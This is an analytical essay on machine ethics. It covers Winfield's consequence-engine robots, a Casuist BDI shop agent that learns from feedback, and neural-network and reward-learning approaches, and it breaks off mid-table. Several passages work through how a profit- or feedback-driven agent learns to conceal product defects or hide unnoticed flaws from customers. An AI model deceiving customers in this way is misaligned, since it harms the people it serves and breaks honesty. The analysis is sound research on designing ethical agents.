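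Winfield and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot and a human near a hole in the ground. The engine simulates each action the robot could take next and scores the result's danger to each of them, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
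| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into human, who doesn't fall |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action that is least dangerous for the human, in this case the collision. The human's safety comes first however much danger the robot faces, so the rule is not quite a utilitarian sum. Adding the two columns would also favour the collision, with a total of 8 against 10 for the next best action. But if standing still exposed the human to a danger of only 5, the sum would favour standing still (5 against 8), while a robot following the rule would still choose the collision to reduce the human's danger from 5 to 4.

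In the experiments, a second robot, H, played the human. The hole was a virtual square of 60 by 60 centimetres in an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres, and H had no sensor for it. The first robot, A, got every robot's position from a tracking system and ran its simulations on a laptop. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in the half-second between decisions it could simulate 300 seconds of movement, enough to test about 30 actions for 10 seconds each. Winfield and colleagues scored these actions with one function that drew A towards its destination and a stronger one that drew it towards a robot in danger.

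On its own, A avoided the hole every time. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route in every run and moved into H's path, which triggered H's collision avoidance and turned H aside. The team then added a third robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Over 33 runs, A rescued at least one of them in about 58 per cent, including both in 9 per cent, and neither in the rest. The engine favoured neither robot, so A tried to go to both. The rescues depended on noise, such as one robot starting a fraction earlier, so that the engine detected its danger first. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models part 2 ethical robot*, calls the failures "dithering". The team could have added a rule for choosing between H and H2, but thought such a rule should be based on ethics rather than engineering convenience.

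The experiment shows that a cheap robot can forecast consequences fast enough to act on them, at least when the only consequence is falling into a hole, which is much easier to simulate than a customer's displeasure. A's model of the arena was fixed in advance, so A could not respond to changes in its environment. A also assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line.

In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield reports that the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper thought the robot was ethical in a limited sense, since it can attend to one kind of moral consideration. Winfield counts it as an explicit ethical agent on Moor's scale, but adds that its rules for minimising harm are hard-coded and that it cannot justify its decisions. The robot is therefore consequentialist but not bottom-up. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only one other project that had put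 moral principles of any kind into a real robot.

### Harm that nobody reports

An agent that relies on feedback learns only about harm that people report. In the example above, half the customers get wet and score the sale at 0.04, while the other half stay dry and score it at 0.36. If those who got wet never answer, the agent's average for concealment is 0.36 instead of 0.20. Angry customers may well answer more often than contented ones, which would pull the average below 0.20. People who weren't party to the sale, such as a friend who lends the customer her coat and gets wet herself, have no chance to answer. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee accept that a more precise calculation would include everyone affected, but do not explain how the agent would find them.

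Forecasting helps here, because an agent with a good causal model can count a soaking even if nobody complains. It helps less with the customer who never notices the concealment, because whether he was harmed depends on what the score is supposed to measure. For Bentham, as Gips notes, good was pleasure and bad was pain, so a defect that nobody feels does no harm. If well-being consists in getting what you want, the customer was harmed, because he wanted a waterproof jacket and didn't get one. An agent could apply this second view by comparing what he asked for with what he received, but it would then no longer be a hedonist.

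### Comparing people and adding them up

All three formulas assume that one person's pleasure can be compared with another's. Gips calls measurement "a tremendous problem" and asks how anyone could predict happiness in a form that can be added across people. One customer's "high" displeasure may be another's "average", and changing that one rating would raise the jacket sale's score from 0.04 to 0.12.

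*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, a philosophical paper about robots that care for patients, answers the claim that feelings can't have numbers with the example of a doctor who asks patients to rate their pain from 1 to 10. The question is frustrating, but after some thought most people settle on a number or a range. The paper adds that theories based on duties have the same difficulty once someone tries to program them. The example is a fair answer, but it is weaker on comparing different people's feelings, since two patients who both answer "six" may be in very different amounts of pain. A shop agent could tolerate some of these errors because they should partly cancel out over many customers, but it could not rely on them cancelling in any one sale.

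Even with perfect measurements, many people object to what the sum permits. Anderson and colleagues say that most ethicists think hedonistic act utilitarianism conflicts with intuition, because it could allow someone to kill one unimportant person to save five important ones. Suppose the shop's agent conceals the defect from 100 customers. Of these, 99 stay dry and score the sale at 0.36, while the last gets caught in a storm in the mountains and scores it at −1, the worst possible. The total is 34.64, and his suffering hardly affects it. The scale makes this worse because it stops at "very high", so hypothermia counts as less than three times as bad as a mild pleasure is good.

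A utilitarian can reply that telling the truth would probably have scored higher still, since most of those customers would have been happy with an honest sale. That is often true, but then whether the man in the mountains is protected depends on the other 99 customers. This is why Anderson and colleagues moved to a theory with several duties, though they still used intensity, duration and the number of people affected to measure how far an act satisfies or violates a duty.

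### Good enough instead of best

Some consequentialists hold a satisficing view, on which an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough, even if another act would have had better ones. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* sets the minimum at an act that makes some people happier overall without making anyone unhappy. By this test, concealment fails if even one customer gets soaked, however the other 99 feel. Telling the truth may also fail if it loses the shop a sale, and an agent that must never make anyone unhappy will often have no permissible act.

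Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, give satisficing a more flexible form with several values. An agent has a threshold for each value, which shows how much the value matters to it. It also gives each proposition, meaning each fact that might hold in the resulting situation, a weight on each value. The acceptable propositions are

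{ p : for every value v, weight(p, v) is not below threshold(v) }

A proposition automatically passes the test for any value that has no bearing on it. The agent may then take only actions that bring about acceptable propositions.

Suppose the shop agent has thresholds of 1 for income and 2 for the customer's comfort. "The customer has unknowingly bought a jacket that leaks" might have a weight of 3 on income and 1 on comfort. It fails on comfort, and no amount of income can make up for that, as it could in a weighted sum. "The customer has knowingly bought a windproof jacket" might have a weight of 2 on both and pass.

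Wyner and colleagues tested the idea on small abstract examples in Prolog, a logic programming language. They added an action that reached the goal but also made an unacceptable proposition true. This increased the number of plans available with an ordinary planner but not with their version, because the agent could not use that action.

This stops one value from outweighing another, but it doesn't settle conflicts between people, because the thresholds apply to the agent's own values. A shop agent with a threshold of 0 for comfort would conceal the defect and still have a clear record. Wyner and colleagues say they are not proposing a moral machine that finds the best moral position. Their method also cannot yet choose between two acceptable actions, and they leave its connection with BDI agents for later work.

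### Time to calculate and reasons to stop

The computation needed to forecast consequences grows quickly with the number of steps. If an agent has 10 possible acts at each step and each act can have 3 outcomes, there are 30 possibilities after one step and 810,000 after four, and the agent must score each of them for everyone affected. The consequence engine could evaluate about 30 actions because it simulated only 10 seconds ahead and tracked two or three robots.

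Bench-Capon thinks criticism of this kind rests on a misunderstanding. Utilitarians offer their principle as a criterion for judging acts, and Bentham did not expect anyone to go through the whole calculation before every moral judgement. An agent can act on good reasons to believe that something will increase or decrease general well-being. *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* includes the effort of gathering information and calculating in its standard for a good enough choice, so a quick, decent choice can be better than a slow, perfect one. It is also not obvious that rules would take less computation. *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (Reynolds, 2005) analysed the time that different ethical positions would need. It placed consequentialism and deontology in equivalent classes, with hedonism needing less time than either.

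A BDI agent would also lose the benefit of having intentions if it judged every act afresh, because intentions are meant to spare it from doing that. Gips points out that a strict utilitarian must ask at every moment, even on the way to the cinema, what would now maximise general well-being. He suggests that robots could live like this, though hardly any human does.

Winfield's robot, A, judged its options afresh every half-second with no memory of its last choice, and when H and H2 were in equal danger it wavered between them. If A had formed an intention to rescue H and kept it until H was either safe or beyond help, it would probably have saved one robot in many of the runs where it saved neither. The repeated simulations did help A steer, though, because they corrected errors in its predictions as it got closer. An agent should therefore probably commit to rescuing one robot but keep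 recalculating how to do it.

*Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?* adopts the two-level utilitarianism of the philosopher R. M. Hare, which offers a reply that suits BDI agents. Hare holds that in everyday life, when time and information are short, people should follow precedents and rules of thumb that have tended to produce good results. They should calculate consequences directly only in "critical thinking", under something closer to ideal conditions. A shop agent built this way would normally keep its intention to sell honestly and would score its options again only when something unusual happened. It would sometimes miss the best act, and a strict act utilitarian would have to call those choices wrong, even if the agent had the best procedure available.

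### Responsibility and voluntariness

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee list two other factors, the actor's responsibility and the voluntariness of the act. They take voluntariness from Wilhelmiina Hämäläinen's formulas for a Catholic theory of ethics, in which it depends on ignorance, passion, fear, violence and habit. For example, ignorance makes an act less voluntary if the actor could have overcome it, and involuntary if he could not.

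These factors are not consequentialist. Suppose the supplier mislabelled the jacket as waterproof and the shop agent sells it in good faith. The customer gets as wet as he would have if the agent had concealed the defect, so his feedback is the same and the score is 0.04 in both cases. Only someone who judges the agent as well as the outcome has a reason to treat the two sales differently. Most of the other factors fit software poorly, since it is unclear what passion or fear would be in a shop agent.

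Still, a consequentialist might use the distinction indirectly, to decide what the agent should learn. After a sale in good faith, a bad score shows that the supplier's labels are unreliable and that the agent should check them. If the agent instead took the score as evidence against its own way of selling, it might stop telling customers that a jacket is waterproof even when it is. An agent that scores only pleasure and displeasure cannot tell which of these lessons to learn.

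## Learning from judged cases: the Casuist BDI-agent

An agent that scores a sale afterwards can use the score when the next customer comes in, though it cannot undo the harm. It needs a memory of past sales and a way to find the relevant ones. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee took both from case-based reasoning.

A surveyor can value a house in a similar way. She looks up a comparable house that sold recently and adjusts its price for an extra bedroom. If the house she is valuing then sells for less, she corrects her estimate and records the sale for next time. Programmers call these steps retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee present the method as a way around the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", the difficulty of turning what experts know into something a program can use.

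### The parts of the system

The Casuist BDI-agent is a BDI agent with case-based reasoning added. The Ethics Producer System simulates a whole domain, such as a shop, with an agent of this kind inside it. It is meant to produce ethical codes for the domain, which designers can use to check other agents' behaviour. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee intend it for any domain that a multi-agent system (a program of several interacting agents) can simulate.

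The system's environment is the simulated domain, where "normal agents" stand in for people. A real person can also take part, as the buyer does in the shop example. The learning agent is called the Ethics Producer Agent, and in the shop it is the seller. It can negotiate with the buyer, act on its experience, or reason from its goals when it has no suitable experience.

Three other components support the learning. The case memory stores past experiences, and the retriever searches it for situations like the present one. The ethical evaluator takes the state of the environment, the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and the feedback on what it did, and returns a score. In the shop, the evaluator uses the formula that gave the concealed sale 0.04. The Casuist BDI-agent's version also considers what kind of entity the action affects.

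### What the agent stores

A stored case has three parts: a problem, a solution and an outcome. The problem includes the agent's state of mind as well as the situation in the shop. Filled in for the jacket, the case might look like this:

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Problem: environment | A light, blue, windproof jacket is in stock |
| Problem: task | The customer wants a light, blue, waterproof jacket |
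| Problem: beliefs | The jacket is not waterproof |
| Problem: desires | More income |
| Problem: intentions | Sell this customer a jacket from stock |
| Solution | Conceal the missing property |
| Outcome | 0.04, "full unethical" |

Storing the beliefs lets the agent make a distinction that the score does not capture. When the agent sells a mislabelled jacket in good faith, the stored belief differs from the one in the concealment case, so the retriever can distinguish the honest mistake from the concealment.

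### The algorithm, branch by branch

In slightly tidied notation, the published algorithm is:

```
BDI  := current beliefs, desires and intentions
E, P := sense()                  (environment and problem)
case := retrieve(E, P, BDI)

if there is no case:
    action := choose_by_goals(E, BDI)
else if the case is ethical:
    action := solution of the case
else:
    action := choose_by_goals(E, BDI)

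store(problem = E, P, BDI;  solution = action;  outcome = EV)
```

EV is the evaluator's score. With the first customer, the memory is empty, so the agent takes the first branch and reasons like an ordinary BDI agent. Its only goal is income, so it conceals the defect.

If the retriever finds a similar case with an ethical outcome, the agent repeats the action stored in it. This branch covers the retrieve and reuse steps of case-based reasoning.

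If the similar case has an unethical outcome, Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee say that the agent will not use the failed action again in a similar situation, and will instead choose among the alternatives according to its goals and the negotiation. They match this branch of the algorithm to the revise step, but the match is loose because revising normally means repairing the old solution, whereas this agent discards it.

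After the first sale, the memory contains one case, the sale of one jacket. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee describe it as a rule of selling ethics: if you want more income from selling more items, it is "full unethical" to conceal concrete information about an item's attributes. But no step in the algorithm turns a case into a rule, so the lesson covers other items only if the retriever treats their sales as similar. The "if" clause, which comes from the desire stored with the case, is also odd because it leaves out a seller who conceals a defect for some other reason, such as saving time.

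### The next buyer

Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's example ends after one customer, but much of what the agent would do next follows from their algorithm. Suppose a second customer asks for a light, blue, waterproof jacket. According to their description, the agent retrieves the first sale, rules out concealment and looks for another way to earn income. If its only other plan is to tell the truth, it does so. But if the plan library also includes telling the customer that the jacket is waterproof, the agent will probably choose that, because a lie sells as many jackets as concealment and nobody has yet complained about it. The agent would have to learn separately that each form of dishonesty is wrong.

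In the printed pseudocode, the agent does not learn even the first lesson. The instruction for an unethical case is the same as the instruction for no case, and it does not refer to the action that failed. The agent therefore chooses again to conceal the defect, this time from the second customer. The pseudocode also never calls the evaluator, so nothing computes the score it stores. The accompanying description includes evaluation, so these are presumably slips in a short conference paper. A programmer could correct them by passing the failed action to the choosing step as forbidden and completing each case only when the feedback arrives.

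The corrected algorithm still has problems, which appear when it runs on the customers from the earlier examples. If the agent conceals the defect, everyone buys. Half of them get wet and score the sale at 0.04, while the other half score it at 0.36. If the agent tells the truth, 40 per cent buy and score the sale at 0.36, while 60 per cent leave, which counts as 0. Assume that the agent has only these two plans, that the retriever returns the most recent similar sale, and that only the labels "ethical" and "full ethical" count as ethical.

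Under the published bands, an act needs at least 0.6 to be "ethical", and none of these scores is that high. The agent's last act therefore always counts as unethical, so it switches each time and conceals the defect from every second customer. With the corrected bands, 0.36 becomes "ethical" and the other two scores become "so so". The agent now conceals the defect until someone gets wet, then tells the truth until someone leaves. The chance that it switches is 0.5 after concealing and 0.6 after telling the truth, so in the long run it conceals the defect from 0.6 / (0.5 + 0.6), or about 55 per cent, of customers.

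| Version of the algorithm | Later customers who do not hear the truth |
|---|---|
| As printed | All |
| Failed action forbidden, published bands | Every other customer |
| Failed action forbidden, corrected bands | About 55 per cent |
| The same, but customers who leave are not recorded | None after the first customer gets wet |

Only the last version becomes reliably honest, because its agent keeps no record of the customers it lost by telling the truth. Averaging all similar sales would make the agent's behaviour steadier but no more honest, because concealment has a higher average than honesty as long as a customer who leaves counts as 0.

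### Which sales are similar?

The calculation above assumed that the retriever recognises a similar sale. Recognising one is probably the hardest part of the design, and Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee deliberately leave the details out of the shop paper. *Real-time retrieval for case-based reasoning in interactive multiagent-based simulations* (2011) identifies the difficulty as deciding which situations to match and how to adapt one to another. *Social Practices* (2022) gives an example in which a stored case and the present situation differ only in that, in one of them, it is 8:50 and the person is late. That difference can change what to do, such as whether to drive fast or carefully.

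A simple retriever could count the features that two situations share. The following table compares the first sale with two new ones, in which one customer buys a stage costume and another buys a climbing rope.

| Feature | First sale | Actor | Climber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Jacket | Jacket | Rope |
| Colour | Blue | Blue | Red |
| Missing property | Waterproof | Waterproof | Safe for climbing |
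| Purpose | Outdoor wear | Stage costume | Climbing |
| Seller's desire | Income | Income | Income |
| Seller knows the property is missing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Features shared with first sale | | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

If the retriever requires half the features to match, the agent applies its lesson to the actor, who doesn't need a waterproof jacket, but not to the climber, who could die without one. Telling the actor about the defect does little harm. With the climber, the agent finds no similar case, so it reasons from its income goal and conceals the defect.

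The designer could give each feature a weight:

similarity = Σ wᵢ mᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here mᵢ is 1 if the two situations match on feature i and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that feature. If the seller's knowledge has a weight of 5 and every other feature has a weight of 1, the similarity between the climber's case and the first sale rises from 0.33 to 0.6, and the agent applies the lesson. But the designer chose that weight because she already thought that knowingly hiding a defect was the morally important feature, so some of the ethics is top-down, even though the weight looks like a technical setting.

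A particularist would object to any fixed weights, because a weighted sum cannot represent one feature changing the importance of another. For the actor, the purpose of the jacket makes the missing property unimportant. Tolmeijer and colleagues say that a particularist machine would have to recognise whether each feature is morally relevant in the given case and how it affects the result. It would need either training on every possible case, which is impossible, or a way of extending its judgements without generalising. *Social Practices* likewise concludes that case-based reasoning needs a very large memory to cover all relevant situations.

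In Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's 2009 algorithm, the agent acts on whatever case the retriever returns. *Case Law Grounding* (2023), a proposal for aligning the decisions of people and AI systems with precedents, adds a step after retrieval to select the precedents that apply. For the actor, the search would return the first sale, but the selection step could reject it because the jacket is for the stage.

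The agent also copies the old solution exactly. Suppose it once did well by saying, "This jacket isn't waterproof." If the next customer wants a warm jacket and the shop has only a thin one, the agent should say that it isn't warm. That requires adapting the stored action, but the algorithm has no step for that.

### Early verdicts and wrong verdicts

The agent may harm many people before it learns its first lesson, because feedback takes time. If five customers a day ask for a waterproof jacket and the first complaint arrives after a week, the agent has by then concealed the defect from about 35 people. The same delay recurs with each kind of sale that its retriever does not recognise.

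Running the shop as a simulation would spare real customers, but if programmers specify how unhappy a simulated buyer is when his jacket leaks, the agent learns a moral judgement they wrote in advance. The simulation could still show them consequences they had not foreseen, such as sales falling as word spreads among buyers. The designers could instead fill the agent's memory with cases that people have already judged, which would make the design a hybrid.

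The first verdict can also be misleadingly good. With the corrected bands, if the customer stays dry, the agent stores the concealment as an "ethical" case and repeats it without checking whether telling the truth would have been better. If the chance of rain is one half, half of all new agents learn from their first sale that concealment is ethical. How long the error lasts depends on the retriever. If it returns the most recent case, a bad sale will come up soon after a customer gets wet, but if it always returns the oldest match, the agent will never correct the mistake.

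The agent satisfices by repeating any action whose score reaches the lower edge of the "ethical" band. This is a reasonable policy for a busy shop, but act utilitarianism requires the best available act, and the agent does not search for it.

Wrongly bad verdicts can be harder to correct than wrongly good ones. Suppose the agent sells a mislabelled jacket in good faith and the customer scores the sale at 0.04. The agent stores the belief that the jacket was waterproof, the act of offering it, and an unethical outcome. When another customer wants a waterproof jacket and the shop has a good one, the stored case matches and the agent rules out selling it. As long as the retriever keeps returning that case, the agent will not try the action again, so it gets no evidence that the verdict was wrong. After a wrongly good verdict, the agent repeats the action, so later customers can complain.

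A careless or malicious customer could cause the same trouble with a single false report. The agent stores every sale and treats them all equally, whereas *Social Practices* describes a final step in which the system adds a new case only if it is different enough from those already stored. That step would keep the memory small, but it would not remove false reports, and it could increase their influence by discarding the ordinary sales that would have outweighed them.

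### Casuistry with a utilitarian score

*Case Repositories* (2023) traces the name "casuistry" to theologians and lawyers of the 14th to 17th centuries, who analysed the circumstances of particular cases instead of strictly applying a theory. It compares the method with the common-law view that principles emerge from cases, and contrasts it with Kant's emphasis on universal maxims. Modern critics rejected casuistry as open to manipulation, since a clever reasoner can often find a precedent that excuses what he already wanted to do. A shop agent could do this automatically if its retriever settled ties in favour of the more profitable precedent. Casuistry's defenders include medical ethicists, who use clear examples to connect abstract principles with complicated patients.

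Casuists compare cases without relying on one master principle, so using a utilitarian formula to judge each case seems inconsistent. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares AI alignment with legal reasoning, offers a partial defence. A case-based model needs some prior understanding of justice and fairness to find a pattern of them in the decisions it is given. The paper likens this to a lawyer who knows what the words of a statute mean but reads past cases to see how courts have used them. On this view, all reasoning from cases requires some standard, so having one does not disqualify the agent as a casuist.

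For a casuist, a clear case can count against a principle. Suppose an elderly customer never notices that his jacket lacks the property he asked for, and he reports very high pleasure (1) for a long time (0.8). The sale scores 0.8, which is "full ethical". A casuist would compare it with other sales in which a seller took advantage of a trusting customer, condemn it, and doubt any formula that approved it. The agent cannot question its evaluator's verdict, so it stores the sale as an example to follow.

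The combination makes more sense as a form of utilitarianism. In Hare's two-level theory, people follow simple general principles in everyday life and calculate consequences only on special occasions. The agent's stored cases could take the place of those principles, and the evaluator could do the calculations. Casuistry would then be the agent's method of storing and applying verdicts determined by utilitarianism. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that machines combining theories without ranking them need a way to resolve conflicts. This agent avoids the problem because only the evaluator issues verdicts.

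Utilitarians and casuists would still disagree about which cases are similar. For a utilitarian, two sales are similar if the same act would cause similar pleasure and displeasure in both. A casuist might also ask whether the customer relied on the seller as an adviser, even if this made no difference to how the customer felt afterwards. The designer has to choose between these views when setting up the retriever, and Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee do not say which they prefer.

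Their agent also treats precedents more rigidly than most casuists would. It copies an ethical precedent and, in the corrected version, forbids an unethical one. *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics* (2026) argues that such strictness belongs to models of legal reasoning, which focus on whether a precedent forces a decision. In ethics, it argues, precedents support defeasible arguments, which hold unless something defeats them. The paper proposes a logical system that generates these arguments from precedents, then uses formal argumentation to decide which to accept when they conflict.

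In the shop example, the sale to the soaked customer would support the argument "do not conceal this". The actor's purpose would support a counterargument that the missing property does not matter here. A third argument, such as that the actor will be performing outdoors, might defeat the counterargument. Such a method would let one feature change the importance of another, which fixed weights cannot do. Someone would still have to supply the precedents and specify which arguments defeat which.

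The evaluator is a separate component, so a designer could replace the utilitarian formula and keep everything else. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee plan to consider the philosopher Diane Jeske's duties to promote the perfection of others, the happiness of one's friends and family, and the happiness of one's future self. It is unclear how the duty to friends and family would apply to a shop agent. An agent that judged its cases by these duties would still learn bottom-up, but it would no longer be consequentialist.

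### Strengths of the design and the missing experiment

The strongest argument for the design is that people can read what the agent has learned. If it refuses to conceal a defect, it can cite the earlier sale and the customer's complaint. A shopkeeper can delete the case if that verdict was wrong. In the survey by Tolmeijer and colleagues, only about 35 per cent of ethical machines explained their output and fewer than 17 per cent let users give feedback, whereas the Casuist BDI-agent depends on feedback. It can also change its behaviour after a single bad sale. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee's other method for judging whether an action is permissible, a neural network, would probably need many examples to do the same.

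The design also fits BDI agents well. Cases use the same beliefs, desires and intentions as the rest of the program, and when the memory holds no useful case, the agent reasons as it would without the memory. This means that an agent with bad original goals still behaves badly in every unfamiliar situation. A better starting goal, such as a desire for satisfied customers, might prevent more harm than the memory does.

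The only evidence Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee give in the shop paper is the single sale, with feedback they made up. Tolmeijer and colleagues class demonstrations of this kind as informal evaluation, which gives a first indication of what a machine can do but does not measure its performance. More than half the papers in their survey had only an informal evaluation or none, and the field had no benchmarks to test against. The survey lists Bruce McLaren's case-based system (2003), which judges cases in engineering ethics, among the few that were tested against experts.

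The missing experiment would put the seller agent in front of many buyers and compare it with two simpler agents. One would be the same BDI agent without a memory, to show whether the cases improve its behaviour. The other would also lack a memory but would follow one handwritten rule, to tell customers about any requested property that an item lacks. If the agent with the rule did as well from the first day, the learning agent would have harmed its early customers needlessly. The learning agent could still do better in situations that the rule does not cover, such as when a customer asks for no particular property but says he is going climbing.

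The experimenters would need to repeat the trial with the customers in different orders, because early verdicts can have lasting effects. They would also need to add some false feedback, and to test the agent on items it had never sold. Finally, people who had not designed the agent should judge its sales, because customers would give high scores to an agent that had learned to conceal only the defects they don't notice.

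## Learning with neural networks, rewards and language models

The Casuist agent keeps each sale as a separate record. An agent can instead use each sale to adjust a set of numbers and then discard the record, as most modern machine learning does. Such an agent needs no retriever, but its designer can no longer look up which sale it learned a particular behavior from.

### A neural network as the judge

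An artificial neural network passes numerical inputs through layers of simple units to compute an output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs match the known answers for a set of examples. In their third paper of 2009, Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee give their BDI agent a network that bases its verdicts on "various effective factors for ethical assessment". The abstract does not list the factors, describe the training data or report any test results, so the following numbers are only an illustration.

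Suppose a network with a single unit judges the jacket sale from the customer's pleasure, his displeasure, and whether the seller knew about the defect (1 for yes, 0 for no):

z = 3 × pleasure − 2 × displeasure − 1 × knew

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line turns z into p, a number between 0 and 1, and the network classifies the act as permissible if p is above 0.5. With the usual feedback (pleasure 0.6, displeasure 0.8), concealment gives z = −0.8 and p = 0.31, so it is impermissible. If the seller believed a false label, z is 0.2 and p is 0.55, so the sale is permissible. The utilitarian formula gave both sales a value of 0.04.

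Training produces the weights. After each example, the program changes every weight by η(y − p)x, where x is the input, y is the correct answer and η is a small step size. If the correct answer for the concealed sale is 0 and η is 0.5, the weight on "knew" moves from −1 to about −1.16, which slightly lowers the network's output for knowing concealment.

The correct answers therefore determine the network's ethics. If they come from customers' feedback scores, the network learns to approximate the utilitarian formula. A network trained on answers from people who think deception is wrong in itself learns that view instead, which makes it bottom-up but not consequentialist.

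A network with more layers can also represent how one feature changes the importance of another, which fixed similarity weights cannot. For example, one unit could respond only when a jacket is not waterproof and the customer plans to wear it outdoors, so the lack of waterproofing would not count against a sale to the actor. The network would need examples of both kinds of customer to learn this. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes an early experiment in which Marcello Guarini trained a network on 22 simple cases. In one, Jack kills Jill and saves innocent lives, which counts as permissible. In another, he kills her and makes a lot of money, which counts as impermissible. Twenty-two cases can cover a few motives and outcomes, but a shop has many more combinations of items, defects and purposes.

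A network that takes only the plan and the agent's beliefs as input could stop the concealment before the sale, without predicting how the customer will feel.

*Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours* (Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin, 2023) describes an agent design by Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee that combines a neural network with a case memory. Like the corrected Casuist agent, this agent rejects an action that turned out badly in a similar case. If it finds no similar case, it acts first, and the network then evaluates the consequences and adds the result to the memory.

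Chaput and colleagues doubt that the design is easy to apply. If the memory records that using 500 watt-hours of electricity was ethical, and the agent now proposes to use 600, someone has to specify how the extra 100 affects the judgment. A neural network could produce a score for 600 watt-hours directly, though that score might be wrong.

### Rewards in place of verdicts

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and receives a number, the reward, after each one. The reward indicates how good the result was but not which action would have been best, so the agent has to try the alternatives. A well-known method called Q-learning keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. The entry estimates the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action. After each action, the agent updates the entry:

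new Q(s, a) = α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)] + (1 − α) Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, s′ is the state that follows, and "max" picks the highest entry among the actions a′ available in that state. The learning rate α sets how much the new experience replaces the old estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose the reward is the customer's feedback score, α is 0.5, γ is 0 and every entry starts at 0. The agent conceals the defect, the customer gets wet, and the entry for concealment becomes 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The agent conceals the defect again, the next customer stays dry, and the entry becomes 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.19. With a smaller α and many sales, the entries settle near the two plans' expected values, 0.20 for concealment and 0.144 for telling the truth, so the agent learns to prefer concealment.

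A higher discount factor can change the result. Suppose any customer who gets wet warns the whole town, so that the shop never sells another jacket, and γ is 0.9. An agent that always tells the truth can expect 0.144 from each customer, which adds up to 0.144 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.44 after discounting. Concealing the defect once and telling the truth afterwards is worth 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.44 = 0.848, since half the time there are no later customers. The agent can learn to tell the truth without a causal model of gossip, as long as its states record whether the shop still has customers. But if customers didn't talk to each other, it would go back to concealing defects.

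*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a work on agents that act on moral reasons, points out that reward-based methods assume the right action is the one with the highest expected return. This resembles consequentialism, but the reward can encode any moral view. For example, a designer who gives the shop agent −10 for every concealment, whatever the weather, has encoded a rule against deception as a reward.

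Rewards can also come directly from people's moral judgements. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023) used people's numerical moral ratings of 50 short action descriptions as rewards in a multi-armed bandit, a simplified learning problem in which an action does not affect what happens next. People may consider much more than consequences when they rate an action, and a single number does not show what they considered.

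In 2018, Wu and Lin proposed adding a second reward based on how far the agent's behaviour differs from that of an average person. Chaput and colleagues object that people often behave badly, for example by driving too fast. In the shop, an agent trained on records of real sales assistants would learn to conceal defects if those assistants concealed them.

### Sharing electricity

Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin tested reward learning in a simulated neighbourhood where buildings share electricity. The small version has 26 agents (20 households, five offices and a school), and the medium version has 100. At each step, an agent receives 11 numbers, such as the time of day and the charge in its battery, and sets six quantities, such as how much electricity to use, buy or sell.

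An ordinary Q-table cannot handle this many possibilities, since two quantities with 1,001 levels each already give about a million actions. The QSOM algorithm therefore groups similar situations and similar actions with self-organising maps, which are grids of units that each store a typical example and move it towards new data. The best settings used 144 typical situations and nine typical actions, which makes a table of 1,296 entries. The agent makes small random changes to a typical action and, if the result is better than expected, shifts the typical action towards the changed version. A second algorithm, QDSOM, uses maps designed to readjust after sudden changes.

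Both algorithms keep exploring indefinitely so that the agents can adapt if the rewards change, for example to reflect new moral standards. They choose actions at random but favor better ones, and a setting called the temperature controls how strongly. With the standard formula and QSOM's best temperature of 0.4, this exploration would lead the shop agent in the gossip example to conceal the defect from nearly one customer in five, even after learning that honesty is better.

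Most of the rewards compare the whole neighbourhood with what it would have been like if the agent had not acted:

reward for agent i = G(everyone acts) − G(everyone except i acts)

G is a measure such as how equally comfort is distributed. This lets a consequentialist include responsibility, because each agent answers only for the difference it makes. In the jacket example, suppose that without the agent every customer would have gone next door and bought a waterproof jacket, an outcome scored at 0.64. Counting only customers, concealment gets 0.20 − 0.64 = −0.44 and telling the truth gets 0.528 − 0.64 = −0.112. Sending everyone next door gets 0, the best of the three.

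Chaput and colleagues rewarded equality, low over-consumption and the agent's own comfort, separately and in combination. The combinations are harder tests because an agent can satisfy the over-consumption reward alone by using no electricity. One combination is a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.8 on the over-consumption reward and 0.2 on comfort, and another multiplies the two. With multiplication, a good result on one measure cannot make up for a very bad one on the other. For example, if the over-consumption reward is 0.9 and comfort is 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.74 but the product is only 0.09.

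Two further rewards changed during the run. In the harder one, agents were at first rewarded only for limiting over-consumption. Equality became half the reward after 2,000 steps, and after 6,000 steps all three considerations counted equally. The team ran each algorithm ten times in each setting and compared it with two established methods based on neural networks, DDPG and MADDPG. These are the average scores with needs that vary over the year:

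| Neighbourhood and reward | QSOM | QDSOM | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, equality | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
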